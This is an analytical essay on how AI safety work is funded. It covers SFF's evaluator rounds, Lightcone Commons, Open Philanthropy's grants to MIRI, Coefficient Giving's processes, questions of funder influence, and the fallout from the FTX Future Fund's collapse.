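A rule like this finds unusual projects that a committee would reject. Suppose twelve evaluators judge a project independently, and each has a 5% chance of strongly liking it. The chance that at least one does is 46%, while the chance that a majority do is almost zero. The rule also helps a bad project with a persuasive founder, who needs to win over only one of the twelve. Discussion should help, since the other eleven can point out what the enthusiast has missed, but they can't veto the grant. The enthusiast's influence also depends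 on how much the funder chooses to defer to them.

### When evaluators have ties to applicants

Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who both work at MIRI, sat on the Main Track in the round that awarded MIRI $1,607,000. SFF published no conflict-of-interest rule with the results and did not say whether either stepped aside when others discussed MIRI.

The figures are somewhat reassuring. Main Track evaluators supplied only $46,000 of MIRI's award, and the Freedom Track supplied the other $1,561,000. But the Main Track also supplied $251,000 of a $593,000 grant to the Eisenstat Research Program, and MIRI was to receive half of that grant on the programme's behalf. The published table doesn't show what each evaluator wanted to fund, so the four Main Track evaluators outside MIRI could have supplied the entire $46,000.

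Lightcone's award is equally hard to interpret. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose public guide strongly endorsed Lightcone, sat on the Freedom Track, but that track supplied only $26,000 of the $1,311,000 award. He may have held back because of his ties to the people who run Lightcone, or the Main Track may already have met most of the need. Three of the twelve evaluators chose to remain anonymous, so nobody outside the process can check their connections.

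Some overlap is probably unavoidable, because the people who know small AI safety projects best usually work on one or have friends who do. Excluding them would leave the donor with evaluators who know little more than the donor does. Tallinn can allow for an evaluator's employer when he decides how closely to follow that evaluator's recommendations. Applicants who lose out to an evaluator's employer have no comparable protection, and it would take SFF very little effort to publish a rule on who must step aside.

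### Growing rounds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announces an expected budget before each round. The next table adds up the rounds for each year. The figures up to 2024 come from SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The 2026 line covers only the main round and comes from Manifund's bulletin.

| Year | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 (fourth quarter) | $1M–$2M | $2.0M |
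| 2020 | $3.3M–$4.5M | $5.4M |
| 2021 | $17M–$22M | $19.4M |
| 2022 | $13M–$18M | $18.1M |
| 2023 | $19M–$31M | $42.3M |
| 2024 | $6M–$19M | $24.0M |
| 2025 | $10M–$20M | $34.9M |
| 2026 (main round) | $14M–$28M | $63M |

The 2023 result includes $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that Tallinn asked SFF to count. Even without it, the total would have been above the expected range, as it has been every year since 2022. SFF may prefer cautious forecasts, but the process also lets Tallinn see what the evaluators want before he decides how much to give. He also has more to spend. *URGENT* (Shapira, 2026) describes him as one of the largest shareholders in Anthropic. In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz's contribution raised the total further, though Tallinn's share alone was more than SFF had planned for.

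The time that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators are given has not grown with its budget. In 2026 they had an official allowance of about 30 hours for more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes each, and the fund asks them only to skim most of these. Some spend far longer than 30 hours, but an evaluator with nine minutes per application will rely on what they already know about the applicants, which favours established organisations and friends of friends.

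To reduce the evaluators' workload, SFF filters applications first. Tallinn and his advisers give budgets for early grants to a group of people called speculators. An applicant needs one of these grants to be sure of a place in the round, and over 95% of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had one. Evaluators can add an application that no speculator backed, but rarely do. For many applicants, then, a single speculator effectively decides the outcome months before the evaluators meet.

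Speculators' early grants usually arrive within a month of approval, while a full round takes six to eight months. An organisation that met the April 2026 deadline could expect a decision in September and its money by the end of the year. SFF deducts the early grant from any larger sum the round later recommends, but the organisation keeps the whole grant if the round recommends less. In 2025, for example, the evaluators thought the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute should get only $85,000, but it had already been awarded an early grant of $235,000.

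SFF also added separate rounds in 2026 for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own evaluators and an expected $2 million to $4 million. It planned to announce the results by the end of November.

### Opening the process to more donors

For most of its history, SFF mainly served one wealthy donor. Lightcone Commons offers much the same process to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Unlike at SFF, applicants don't need a speculator's grant, and evaluators can skip meetings and ignore applications outside their expertise. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them, and Lightcone takes a separate 3% fee.

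In July 2026 Habryka expected the first round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million. His provisional list of funders shows how far the platform still depended on familiar money:

| Funder | Provisional amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10M, if others gave $10M |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5M |
| Two anonymous donors | at least $5M together |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2M |
| ARM Fund (AI Risk Mitigation Fund) | about $2M |
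| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | about $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | about $100,000 |

Tallinn and Moskovitz account for about 60% of this. By 1 November the forecast for the round had risen to $45 million, and later that month Lightcone Commons announced that its funders had decided on their grants.

The 3% fee on $45 million would bring Lightcone about $1.35 million before discounts for large funders. That is almost as much as it had needed from donors to survive the previous winter, so the platform could do much to secure its future. Habryka also selects most of the evaluators and is one himself. He can't block a grant between other people, and funders can bring their own evaluators, but he is involved in more of the process than anyone else.

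An evaluator who directs $5 million earns $100,000 from the 2% fee. The fee encourages evaluators to work carefully, because funders who trust them will send more money their way, but it also encourages them to recommend what the largest funders already like. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI were both due to evaluate the first round, and Habryka's announcement sets no rule about recommending one's own employer. Instead, it relies on openness within the group. By default, every funder and evaluator can see the order in which each evaluator would fund projects, so a self-serving choice would be visible to the funders.

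Critics of the announcement worried that decisions would take too long. One reader worked out that applicants might wait two to five months for an answer, longer than at other major grantmakers. Habryka replied that only the first round needed a fixed deadline, that the average wait would then be around two months, and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in 2027.

The platform also lets funders give chosen people a budget for immediate grants. Suppose one of them gives a project $10,000 and the next round allocates that project $50,000. The project gets another $40,000, and the remaining $10,000 goes back into the person's budget. If the round allocates nothing, the budget stays $10,000 smaller. This rewards people who can predict what the evaluators will like, which isn't quite the same as finding good projects. To correct for that, Habryka encourages funders to enlarge the budgets of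 people whose grants later turn out well.

Other programmes can also take applications through the platform. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* invites applications to a fund sponsored by the nonprofit Ought and also enters them in the ordinary round. The platform also imports recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund. This saves applicants time, but it may make funders' decisions less independent of one another. In future rounds, evaluators will be able to read earlier evaluators' comments on an applicant, so one bad review could count against a project for years.

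### Other ways to delegate

A donor who doesn't want to take part in a round can delegate the judgement in simpler ways, which differ in how much say the donor keeps.

| Method | Who judges projects | Who has the last word | Pace | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFF | Invited evaluators | Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | Six to eight months, or about one for early grants | Every grant, but few reasons |
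| Lightcone Commons | Invited evaluators or the funders | Each funder | About two months after the deadline | A report on the round |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Its fund managers | The fund managers | Applications open all year | A public database of grants |
| Manifund regranting | One chosen person | That person | No round or committee to wait for | Proposals and grants |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Its managers | Its managers | Meant for urgent gaps | Very little |
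| Longview Philanthropy | Its staff | The client | Depends on the client | Totals and some grants |

Giving to the Long-Term Future Fund takes the least work, because donors contribute to a common pool and its managers choose the grants. A donor who dislikes the results can only stop giving. This arrangement suits somebody with $5,000 better than somebody with $5 million, who could get a say in individual grants elsewhere.

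Under Manifund's regranting programme, a donor gives a budget to one person, called a regranter, who decides how to spend it. A regranter who already knows a researcher can fund them after a single conversation. Nobody else has to agree, so the method suits small, strange or urgent projects, and a bad grant loses a limited amount of money. The donor can later look at the regranter's public record and decide whether to renew the budget. A $5 million grant made this way would be much riskier, since no second person has to check the reasoning.

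The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund also aims to move quickly, but it discloses so little that Manifund's compilers could itemise only a small part of its giving. Some policy grants may need discretion, and the fund's existing donors may well see detailed accounts. Prospective donors, however, have to judge the fund mainly by the reputation of the people who run it.

Longview leaves the final decision with its clients, but those who approve every recommendation without reading it closely have in effect handed that decision to Longview. Coefficient Giving offers similar help. Its staff reported in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they were advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give.

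All these arrangements draw on the same small group of experts. Caleb Parikh heads the Long-Term Future Fund, manages the ARM Fund and agreed to evaluate for Lightcone Commons, where both funds are donors. Mowshowitz evaluates for SFF and Lightcone Commons. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* argues that there are not enough grantmakers for the money the field expects. If new billionaires all consult the same few advisers, applicants will have more sources of money but hardly any more independent opinions.

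SFF has tried to widen its group of evaluators. Scott Alexander, a blogger who runs a small grants programme, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428* that he would help evaluate its 2026 applications. Liron Shapira of *Doom Debates* was a Main Track evaluator in the same round. They bring different contacts and tastes, although both already belong to the AI safety community.

### Gifts without a selection process

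Two of the largest individual gifts in the field were made without evaluators or grant rounds. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams, using Elon Musk's $10 million and a grant from Open Philanthropy. Musk had chosen an institution he trusted, and the institute chose the projects through an open competition.

Vitalik Buterin's gift in 2021 was far larger. The creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent him an enormous quantity of it without being asked, and he gave a large part to the institute. At the market price the coins were worth about $665 million, roughly nineteen times what SFF distributed in 2025, though nobody could have sold so many at that price. The institute used some of the money to set up fellowships in Buterin's name, which doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers had to apply for.

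## How does a foundation decide, and does it steer the field?

At a large foundation, staff choose what to fund all year and have to defend their choices to colleagues. Open Philanthropy described one such choice in unusual detail in 2016, when it considered a grant to MIRI. It explained that it and others had found MIRI's work hard to assess, and that it expected donors to want a frank opinion.

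### Five results and a hundred hours

MIRI had a budget of about $2 million a year and roughly $2.5 million in reserve. Nate Soares, its director, said that with $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves he would not spend additional time on fundraising. A grant of $1.5 million a year for two years would have closed much of that gap and let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

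Nick Beckstead, a programme officer, led the investigation with his colleague Daniel Dewey. They asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. They preferred work by newer staff because a larger grant would pay for more recruits, and recent recruits were the best guide to what the next ones might produce. This also avoided older papers that Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, might have helped write. Of the five results MIRI sent, four concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to logical statements that would take too much computation to check. The fifth concerned how a computer system could reason reliably about computations like its own.

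Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Christiano, Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Christopher Olah) divided up the four written papers so that two advisers read each one. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student acted as outside reviewers. MIRI had not yet written up its last result, logical induction, and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, after an in-person presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, while Beckstead asked about management, staffing and money. Then the programme officers, the advisers and Karnofsky met for a whole day.

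The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one paper was an exception and they disagreed about another. The advisers thought the output was about what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

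MIRI had predicted that, even if it had made real progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If that was right, the bad reviews were weak evidence of bad work. But a group that had achieved nothing could make the same prediction, and Open Philanthropy found no compelling alternative test. MIRI (2016) called the criticisms generally reasonable, but still thought two of the papers were important steps because they had led directly to logical induction.

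After the review, the staff felt they could make a case for any figure between nothing and $1.5 million a year. They settled on $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. They thought their low opinion of the research might be wrong, since so few people were qualified to judge it. They also wanted to reward MIRI for describing the alignment problem early and in depth, and to attract more researchers to the field. Part of the grant compensated MIRI's senior staff for the time the review had taken. But the foundation's staff also thought MIRI's undiplomatic style had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the subject.

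They also chose the sum partly to signal that they saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse it enough to meet all its needs.

### What convinces a programme officer

The anonymous supporter in MIRI's *Donor Story #1* spent months checking whether the argument about AI risk was sound. Beckstead and Dewey worked for a funder that had already accepted the argument, so it didn't set MIRI apart from other applicants. They wanted to know how MIRI's research compared with other research they could fund. In an essay comparing philanthropy with investment, one of Open Philanthropy's staff argued more generally that a project can have an outstanding leader and succeed on its own terms, yet not be an outstanding grant because its cause matters too little. Peter Thiel's praise for MIRI's talented people would have covered only part of what a programme officer needs to know.

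A programme officer also has to consider things that somebody giving $1,000 can ignore, such as how much other donors will read into the grant. The two also want different documents. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a staff member explained that MIRI doesn't publish exhaustive lists of outputs and budgets because it wants the freedom to try many odd projects, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one. A programme officer who must write a case for senior colleagues will find that harder to accept than a supporter who has followed MIRI for ten years.

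Still, trust in particular people matters to both foundations and individual donors. Open Philanthropy's next grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute came a year later and was worth $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* attributes the increase largely to one very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an excellent reputation, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers also rated the reviewer as outstanding. Most of the advisers' opinions and arguments still left the staff sceptical. A donor who gives because a brilliant friend vouches for the charity does something similar, but reads less first.

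Open Philanthropy's second reason was that it had by then made several other grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement. This reason was unrelated to MIRI's work, and an applicant can't do much about such a reason except apply again later.

The two grants after that were larger per year, and the published explanations were much shorter.

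| Year | Amount | Per year | How Open Philanthropy set the sum | Main reasons it published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | $0.5M | Staff judgement after technical reviews | Doubt about its own negative assessment; MIRI's early contributions |
| 2017 | $3.75M over three years | $1.25M | About half of a conservative budget estimate | One very positive review; less worry about signalling |
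| 2019 | $2.65M over two years | $1.3M, on top of the 2017 grant | Average of a committee's votes | Much the same pros and cons as before |
| 2020 | $7.7M over two years | $3.9M | Average of a committee's votes | Much the same pros and cons as before |

The committee consisted of staff and trusted outside advisers, who each voted on how to divide a fixed budget among several grantees. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes. If four of five members vote for $1 million and the fifth votes for $11 million, the grant is $3 million, whereas a majority vote would make it $1 million. Open Philanthropy wanted to leave room for individual judgement, much as SFF does.

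The staff had set up the committee because Open Philanthropy provided so much of these grantees' funding, and they found it hard to know the grantees well enough to hold them to account. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* also warned that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations were deeper than they were. For example, the 2020 grant brought MIRI's annual sum to almost eight times what it had been four years earlier, and a donor might well have concluded that MIRI had answered the reviewers' doubts. Open Philanthropy said only that its view of the pros and cons was similar to before and that the committee had set the figure.

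About $1.5 million of that grant was supposed to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later ended its partnership with him, and other funders covered his share, as MIRI (2020) noted in an update. If Delo had promised the money to MIRI directly, his departure might have left it with two or three fewer researchers.

Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million in 2026. MIRI credited the gift to him personally and did not mention Coefficient Giving, so it may not have gone through a process like the one in 2016.

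### Twelve days

Most of Coefficient Giving's grants now begin when one of its investigators approaches an organisation, although it also runs some open calls. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, the investigator first talks to the organisation and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree, the investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The investigator asks what the organisation would do with grants of different sizes and what could go wrong, then sends a fuller case to senior staff, who usually decide within a week or two.

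Approval by Coefficient Giving's leadership isn't legally final. Another body, such as Good Ventures, makes its own checks and pays the grant. But more than 99.5% of approved grants have been paid, and grantees themselves cancelled or postponed most of the exceptions. In 2024, the median American charity waited 22 days for payment, while the median foreign university waited 76.

Coefficient Giving doesn't normally require written reports after it makes a grant. The grant's investigator usually checks in about every six months, by phone or with a form, and begins another investigation when a renewable grant is about to end. At least one of its funds asks for a list of achievements, goals for the next two years and a budget. Grantees can also submit a second, larger budget, as long as the first is no bigger than their current one.

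In 2026 the AI and biosecurity teams made this process faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, and staff have removed steps that caused delays. Coefficient Giving cites a $10 million grant to Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in mathematics and is setting up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved the grant 12 days after its first conversation with him. The 2016 grant to MIRI was a twentieth of the size, but Dewey's study alone took 100 hours, the equivalent of about 12 working days.

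Whether the faster process does more good depends on what is scarce and on what happens when a grant goes wrong. Suppose a grantmaker can investigate either 10 projects a year carefully or 30 quickly, and all the grants are the same size. Suppose also that 70% of the careful choices and 50% of the quick ones turn out well.

| | 10 careful grants | 30 quick grants |
|---|---|---|
| Good grants | 7 | 15 |
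| Bad grants | 3 | 15 |
| Net result if a bad grant only wastes money | 7 | 15 |
| Net result if a bad grant does as much harm as a good one does good | 4 | 0 |

If the budget covered only ten grants under either approach, the careful one would also produce more good grants, seven rather than five. Coefficient Giving says that staff time limits it more than anything else, which favours speed. Speed also suits research, where failure often means papers that nobody uses, better than it suits political campaigns or work that might help companies build dangerous systems sooner.

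The MIRI review also suggests that scrutiny can take more effort than its results justify. After well-qualified people had spent months reading, the staff still thought that giving either nothing or $1.5 million a year was defensible. But they did identify the main uncertainty, which was whether good mathematics would make AI any safer. Tsimerman's medal is excellent evidence that he can do mathematics and recognise others who can. It is much weaker evidence that those people will produce anything useful for safety, and 12 days is a short time to find out whether they will.

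Requiring fewer approvals also leaves fewer people to notice a conflict of interest. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires investigators to keep a list of relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors who might be connected to their grants. The legal team can then tell investigators to inform the other approvers, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw. Such safeguards are necessary in a small field. Alexander Berger, the foundation's chief executive, disclosed in his 2026 letter that his wife had just joined the staff of MATS, a Coefficient Giving grantee. The policy's public summary doesn't describe how the foundation resolved any particular case, but SFF published nothing comparable to the policy alongside its 2025 results.

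Other donors often can't see the reasoning behind a grant either. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* explains that the communications team drafts each page, the investigator approves it and the grantee may get to suggest corrections. Open Philanthropy publishes almost all its grants, but leaves some out to protect grantees' safety or privacy, or to avoid helping political opponents. Pages written this way are likely to be accurate about what the money is for, but they are a poor place to look for doubts about the grantee. The 2016 page, which listed several, was an exception.

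### Foundations that start from other harms

Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation, gave 27 research groups safety grants of about $370,000 each. The total was $10 million, the same as the Tsimerman grant. If most of the groups fail, the foundation still learns something from the rest, but none of the grants is large enough to build an institute.

Older foundations tend to start from different problems. In a 2023 article that ABC News carried, the *Chronicle of Philanthropy* reported that the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations were funding research on harms that AI was already causing. With two other funders, they gave $3.7 million to start the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies how AI affects marginalised groups. Its founder, Timnit Gebru, and another grantee, Joy Buolamwini, had shown that facial-recognition tools did not work equally well across races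 and genders. Their findings helped persuade Amazon, IBM and other companies to pull back from the technology in 2020.

A programme officer can point to that result, and critics can check it. Nobody can point to a similar result for preventing extinction. This makes grants to reduce present harms easier to defend to a board, though it doesn't show that those harms matter more.

Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations formed in 2025, takes a similar approach and is concerned with present harms and public accountability. Some of its planned grants would give underrepresented people more influence over how AI develops. Another intended grantee is the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which defends people's right to keep personal data private, according to EPIC's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI* (2025). These priorities would do little for an applicant whose case rests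 on the chance that AI kills everyone. MIRI, for example, would probably struggle to get a first conversation with Humanity AI, even if its papers were reviewed well. Small organisations therefore have fewer possible funders than the number of foundations interested in AI suggests.

### Grantees that depend on one funder

The charge that one funder steers AI safety starts from organisations' dependence on its money. Open Philanthropy recognised this danger early and usually avoided giving more than half of an organisation's budget, to keep the grantee independent and make its finances less fragile. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) reports that the three-year grant was conditional on MIRI raising the other half of its budget elsewhere. This made individual donors more important to MIRI, because their gifts both paid for research and helped it qualify for the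 foundation's money.

Open Philanthropy exceeded the limit. Its two grants for 2020 and 2021 came to $4.38 million a year, which MIRI expected to be roughly 60% of its budget. Tax filings show that MIRI spent $14.5 million in those two years, and the grants did cover 60% of it. To replace them, MIRI would have had to raise about seven times as much each year as its 2019 fundraising drive brought in. By 2023, Open Philanthropy had also provided most of the Center for AI Safety's support.

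A funder in that position hardly needs to tell researchers what to work on. In early 2025, the technical team at Coefficient Giving published a detailed list of research directions and invited proposals. The team's giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. A researcher with two good ideas, only one of which was on the list, had an obvious reason to propose that one.

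Coefficient Giving's reply is in Berger's letter. He warned his staff against believing that a funder has all the answers and treating grantees almost like subcontractors. For years the organisation had mostly asked whether each project was good enough for its cost, whatever the project's strategy, and he thought this had kept staff open to what grantees knew. He also wants staff to take responsibility for whole problems and create organisations that don't exist yet, and he admits that the two aims conflict. The second plainly involves steering, and he gives no rule in the letter for how much is too much.

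MIRI's history is fairly good evidence against the strong version of the charge. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought in 2016 that other research directions were more promising. MIRI kept pursuing its own, stopped publishing most of its results in 2018, and received its largest grant two years later. However, MIRI was unusually well connected. It had argued with Karnofsky for years, and Open Philanthropy regarded MIRI as especially close to its own values. A young researcher without that history might be much less willing to ignore a funder's preferences.

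### Does research follow the money?

*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a LessWrong post, finds that grants and publications rarely go together. Interpretability received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. In AI governance, the money came before the publications, as we would expect if grants decided what researchers studied.

The interpretability result calls for caution because general support for a laboratory can pay for interpretability work without being labelled that way, and AI companies employ many of the people who do this work. Companies may well direct research more by employing researchers than foundations do by making grants. Sarah Myers West, who runs the AI Now Institute, told the *Chronicle* that industry was shaping the whole field of research. The governance result is closer to what the critics would expect, but the same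 pattern would appear if a funder had correctly predicted that the field would grow.

Sociologists have studied influence that a count of papers would miss. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues trace how the AI safety community's ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises their concerns that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, that a fairly small group has a large influence on policy, and that members may come to think alike.

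This fits how Open Philanthropy judged MIRI in 2017, when the decisive opinion came from a reviewer whom at least one of the foundation's close advisers rated as outstanding. But an ethnography can't show what these researchers would have studied with a different funder. People who already agreed about AI risk may have found the same forums, jobs and funder.

*Epistemic Norms* proposes that researchers document their methods, publish their materials and disclose attempts to break their own results, so that outsiders can challenge them. Funders who required this would steer how researchers work while leaving them free to choose their subjects. MIRI would not have met the requirement in 2020 because it had a policy of not publishing.

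### Reputation and Washington

Funders also shape a field by what they refuse to support. Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work in 2024, and Lightcone lost a major source of income as a result. In the comments on *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship, and EA*, a reader relayed a related complaint from Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, that many institutions linked to effective altruism won't fund public campaigns for a pause because they could lose influence by doing so.

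Elmore's complaint is hard to test, because rejected applicants rarely learn the real reason. But reputation has affected grants. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that it worried that researchers would avoid the subject for fear of being associated with MIRI, and it kept its grant to MIRI small, partly to limit how much it appeared to endorse the organisation. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that seeming weird is a disadvantage, but that philanthropy has a natural role in supporting causes most people wouldn't vote for. He is less confident in his letter, where he expects that working with more donors will tempt his staff to be more cautious. Moskovitz's gift to MIRI, which now warns the public about the race to superintelligence, shows that he at least will pay for a blunt message.

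The best-known press criticism concerned policy. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico was concerned that the network put the risk of an AI apocalypse at the top of the agenda, could crowd out other worries, and might benefit leading AI companies tied to it. Fortune (2023) went further and called the influence covert.

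The evidence differs for each of these accusations. The fellows' salaries did give people backed by one funder a place in policymaking. The claim about companies is less clear. Days later, Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that some of the groups funded by Moskovitz and others wanted limits on developing advanced models, which would restrict the leading companies too. As for secrecy, Open Philanthropy publishes nearly all its grants, but it makes an exception for contentious political work, so outsiders can't be sure the list is complete.

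Berger defends paying for this kind of expertise. He told Smith that governments have had trouble keeping specialist staff, and that philanthropy can train people before governments are ready to regulate. Regulators may later hire some of them, he said. His argument answers the complaint that Washington would be better off without the money, at least where an office would otherwise have nobody who understands AI.

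It doesn't answer the complaint about crowding out. His other defence, that philanthropy should back causes without majority support, works well for vaccines and research but less well for Congress, where members are supposed to answer to majorities. Members still make the decisions and can ignore a fellow's advice, but an office with only one adviser on AI has nobody to point out what that adviser has left out.

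## What happens to budgets when a large funder arrives or leaves?

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI covered about half of MIRI's expected budget for three years. MIRI could therefore offer someone a job knowing where about half of the salary would come from two years later, which a one-year grant of the same annual size would not have allowed.

Organisations turn extra income into growth mostly by hiring. By McAleese's rule of thumb, a researcher who earns $150,000 costs about $300,000 a year. A $300,000 grant would cover one year, but few good candidates will leave a secure job for a post that may end in twelve months. An organisation that wants to promise two years needs $600,000 before it hires. An extra $3 million therefore pays for ten new researchers for one year or five for two.

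### One reserve, two kinds of donor

An organisation that spends $3 million a year and has $1.5 million in reserve could keep running for six months if all its income stopped.

Suppose first that 600 people give the organisation an average of $5,000 a year, which covers its costs. If a tenth of them stop giving and nobody replaces them, it falls short by $300,000 a year. Its reserve can cover that for five years, which is plenty of time to find 60 new donors.

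Now suppose that one grantmaker supplies 80% of the income, or $2.4 million, and individuals give the other $600,000. The organisation spends far less time on fundraising, and it might not have reached its present size without the grantmaker. When the grantmaker withdraws, the organisation starts losing $200,000 a month. The table shows how long its reserve lasts, excluding severance pay.

| What happens next | Reserve lasts |
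|---|---|
| It keeps spending $3M a year | 7.5 months |
| It halves its spending after three months | 15 months |
| It halves its spending at once | 20 months |
| It keeps spending $3M a year, and the grantmaker pays for one final year | 19.5 months |

Halving spending probably means laying off about half the staff, and each month of delay makes the money run out sooner. But a director who acts at once may lay off people whose salaries a new funder would have covered. A full SFF round takes six to eight months, so an organisation that kept everyone and applied on the day it lost its grant could run out of money around the time it got an answer.

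Small donors can also stop giving at the same time, as some of MIRI's may have done when cryptocurrency prices fell before its 2019 fundraising drive. If 40% of the 600 donors stopped at once, the reserve would last 15 months, twice as long as it would if the grantmaker left.

### The FTX Future Fund

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the Future Fund in February 2022, mainly with money from its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried. The fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion, according to Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*. It especially wanted to fund projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

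By June its staff had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

| How the fund chose | Grants and investments | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Staff found the project themselves | 25 | $73M |
| Regranters and outside recommenders | 168 | $31M |
| Open call for applications | 69 | $27M |

AI accounted for 76 of these and about $20 million, or 15% of the money. The fund gave more than 100 regranters budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours.

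The Future Fund had committed more than $160 million by 1 September. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) adds $50 million from regranters to that figure. The fund's June total already included regrants, so the $210 million total may count some money twice.

FTX also invested roughly $500 million in Anthropic, 25 times what the Future Fund had given to AI work by June, so the investment would make up most of any funding total that included it. After the bankruptcy, FTX's estate could sell its Anthropic shares to repay creditors, whereas a charity that had spent its grant on salaries had no comparable asset to sell.

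In November 2022 FTX could not return its customers' money and went bankrupt. The team running its Future Fund, including Nick Beckstead and Leopold Aschenbrenner, resigned on 10 November. They could no longer process grants and expected many of the promised grants to go unpaid. Their resignation letter, reported in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), gave no total for the unpaid grants.

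An unpaid grant does the most damage to an organisation that has already acted on the promise of it. If a charity had hired three people because it expected $900,000, it had three more salaries to pay and no extra income. Under accrual accounting, its books might already have shown the grant as income.

### What the estate could reclaim

Grantees could also lose money they had already received. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, an account by somebody with an FTX grant, explains that an American bankruptcy estate can easily reclaim payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy and may be able to reclaim those made up to two years before. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, so the 90-day period began in mid-August.

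This possibility shortens an organisation's runway even if nobody sues. If $600,000 of the $1.5 million reserve in the example above had come from FTX, a careful board would set that money aside, cutting the runway from 7.5 months to 4.5.

The estate does not seem to have pursued everyone. The grantee in *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* received one email, supposedly from the estate, that looked like a scam, and then heard nothing. The legal deadline passed in November 2024. Acquaintances were keeping their money, but the grantee felt unable to justify that choice to a stranger and considered returning the grant voluntarily.

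*ImpCo, don't injure yourself by returning FTXFF money* argues against returning grants from the FTX Future Fund. On this view, a grantee is no more implicated in FTX's wrongdoing than a plumber who worked on its offices, and returned money might never reach the customers who lost theirs. The plumber comparison works well for a researcher who has finished the funded project, but less well for a grantee with unspent money, who hasn't yet done the work it was meant to pay for.

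The FTX estate sued Lightcone Infrastructure over payments made in 2022, which totalled about $4.9 million according to reports of the court filings. Two years after FTX collapsed, Oliver Habryka wrote in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* that Lightcone had returned about half of the money it received from the Future Fund and spent another 15% of that money on lawyers, leaving it with about 35%. He also spent most of his energy on the case for a year. Jaan Tallinn and an organisation linked to SFF provided $1.7 million towards the settlement, and Tallinn planned to recover $1.29 million by withholding part of Lightcone's later grants.

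Habryka had distrusted Bankman-Fried before the collapse, and said in the comments below the letter from Beckstead and colleagues that he had warned people about Bankman-Fried's reputation for dishonesty. He took the money anyway, partly because funders who were more honest would then have more to spend on others, and partly because he expected it to give Lightcone more independence. But he preferred a different lender for a property purchase, since he didn't want a long relationship with FTX. He considered whether the donor was a good person to be associated with, but seems to have given little weight to the chance that a dishonest donor's money belonged to somebody else.

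### A building that outlasted its boom

FTX's effect on Lightcone's costs went beyond its grants. Habryka says FTX never paid for the Lighthaven campus directly, though the court filings reportedly describe a $1 million deposit on the property as an unpaid loan. But FTX did encourage Lightcone to expand aggressively. Lightcone bought a hotel for $16.5 million and renovated it for about $6 million, and Habryka didn't plan for it to break even because money was so plentiful. He has since said that without FTX, nobody would have been willing to take the risk.

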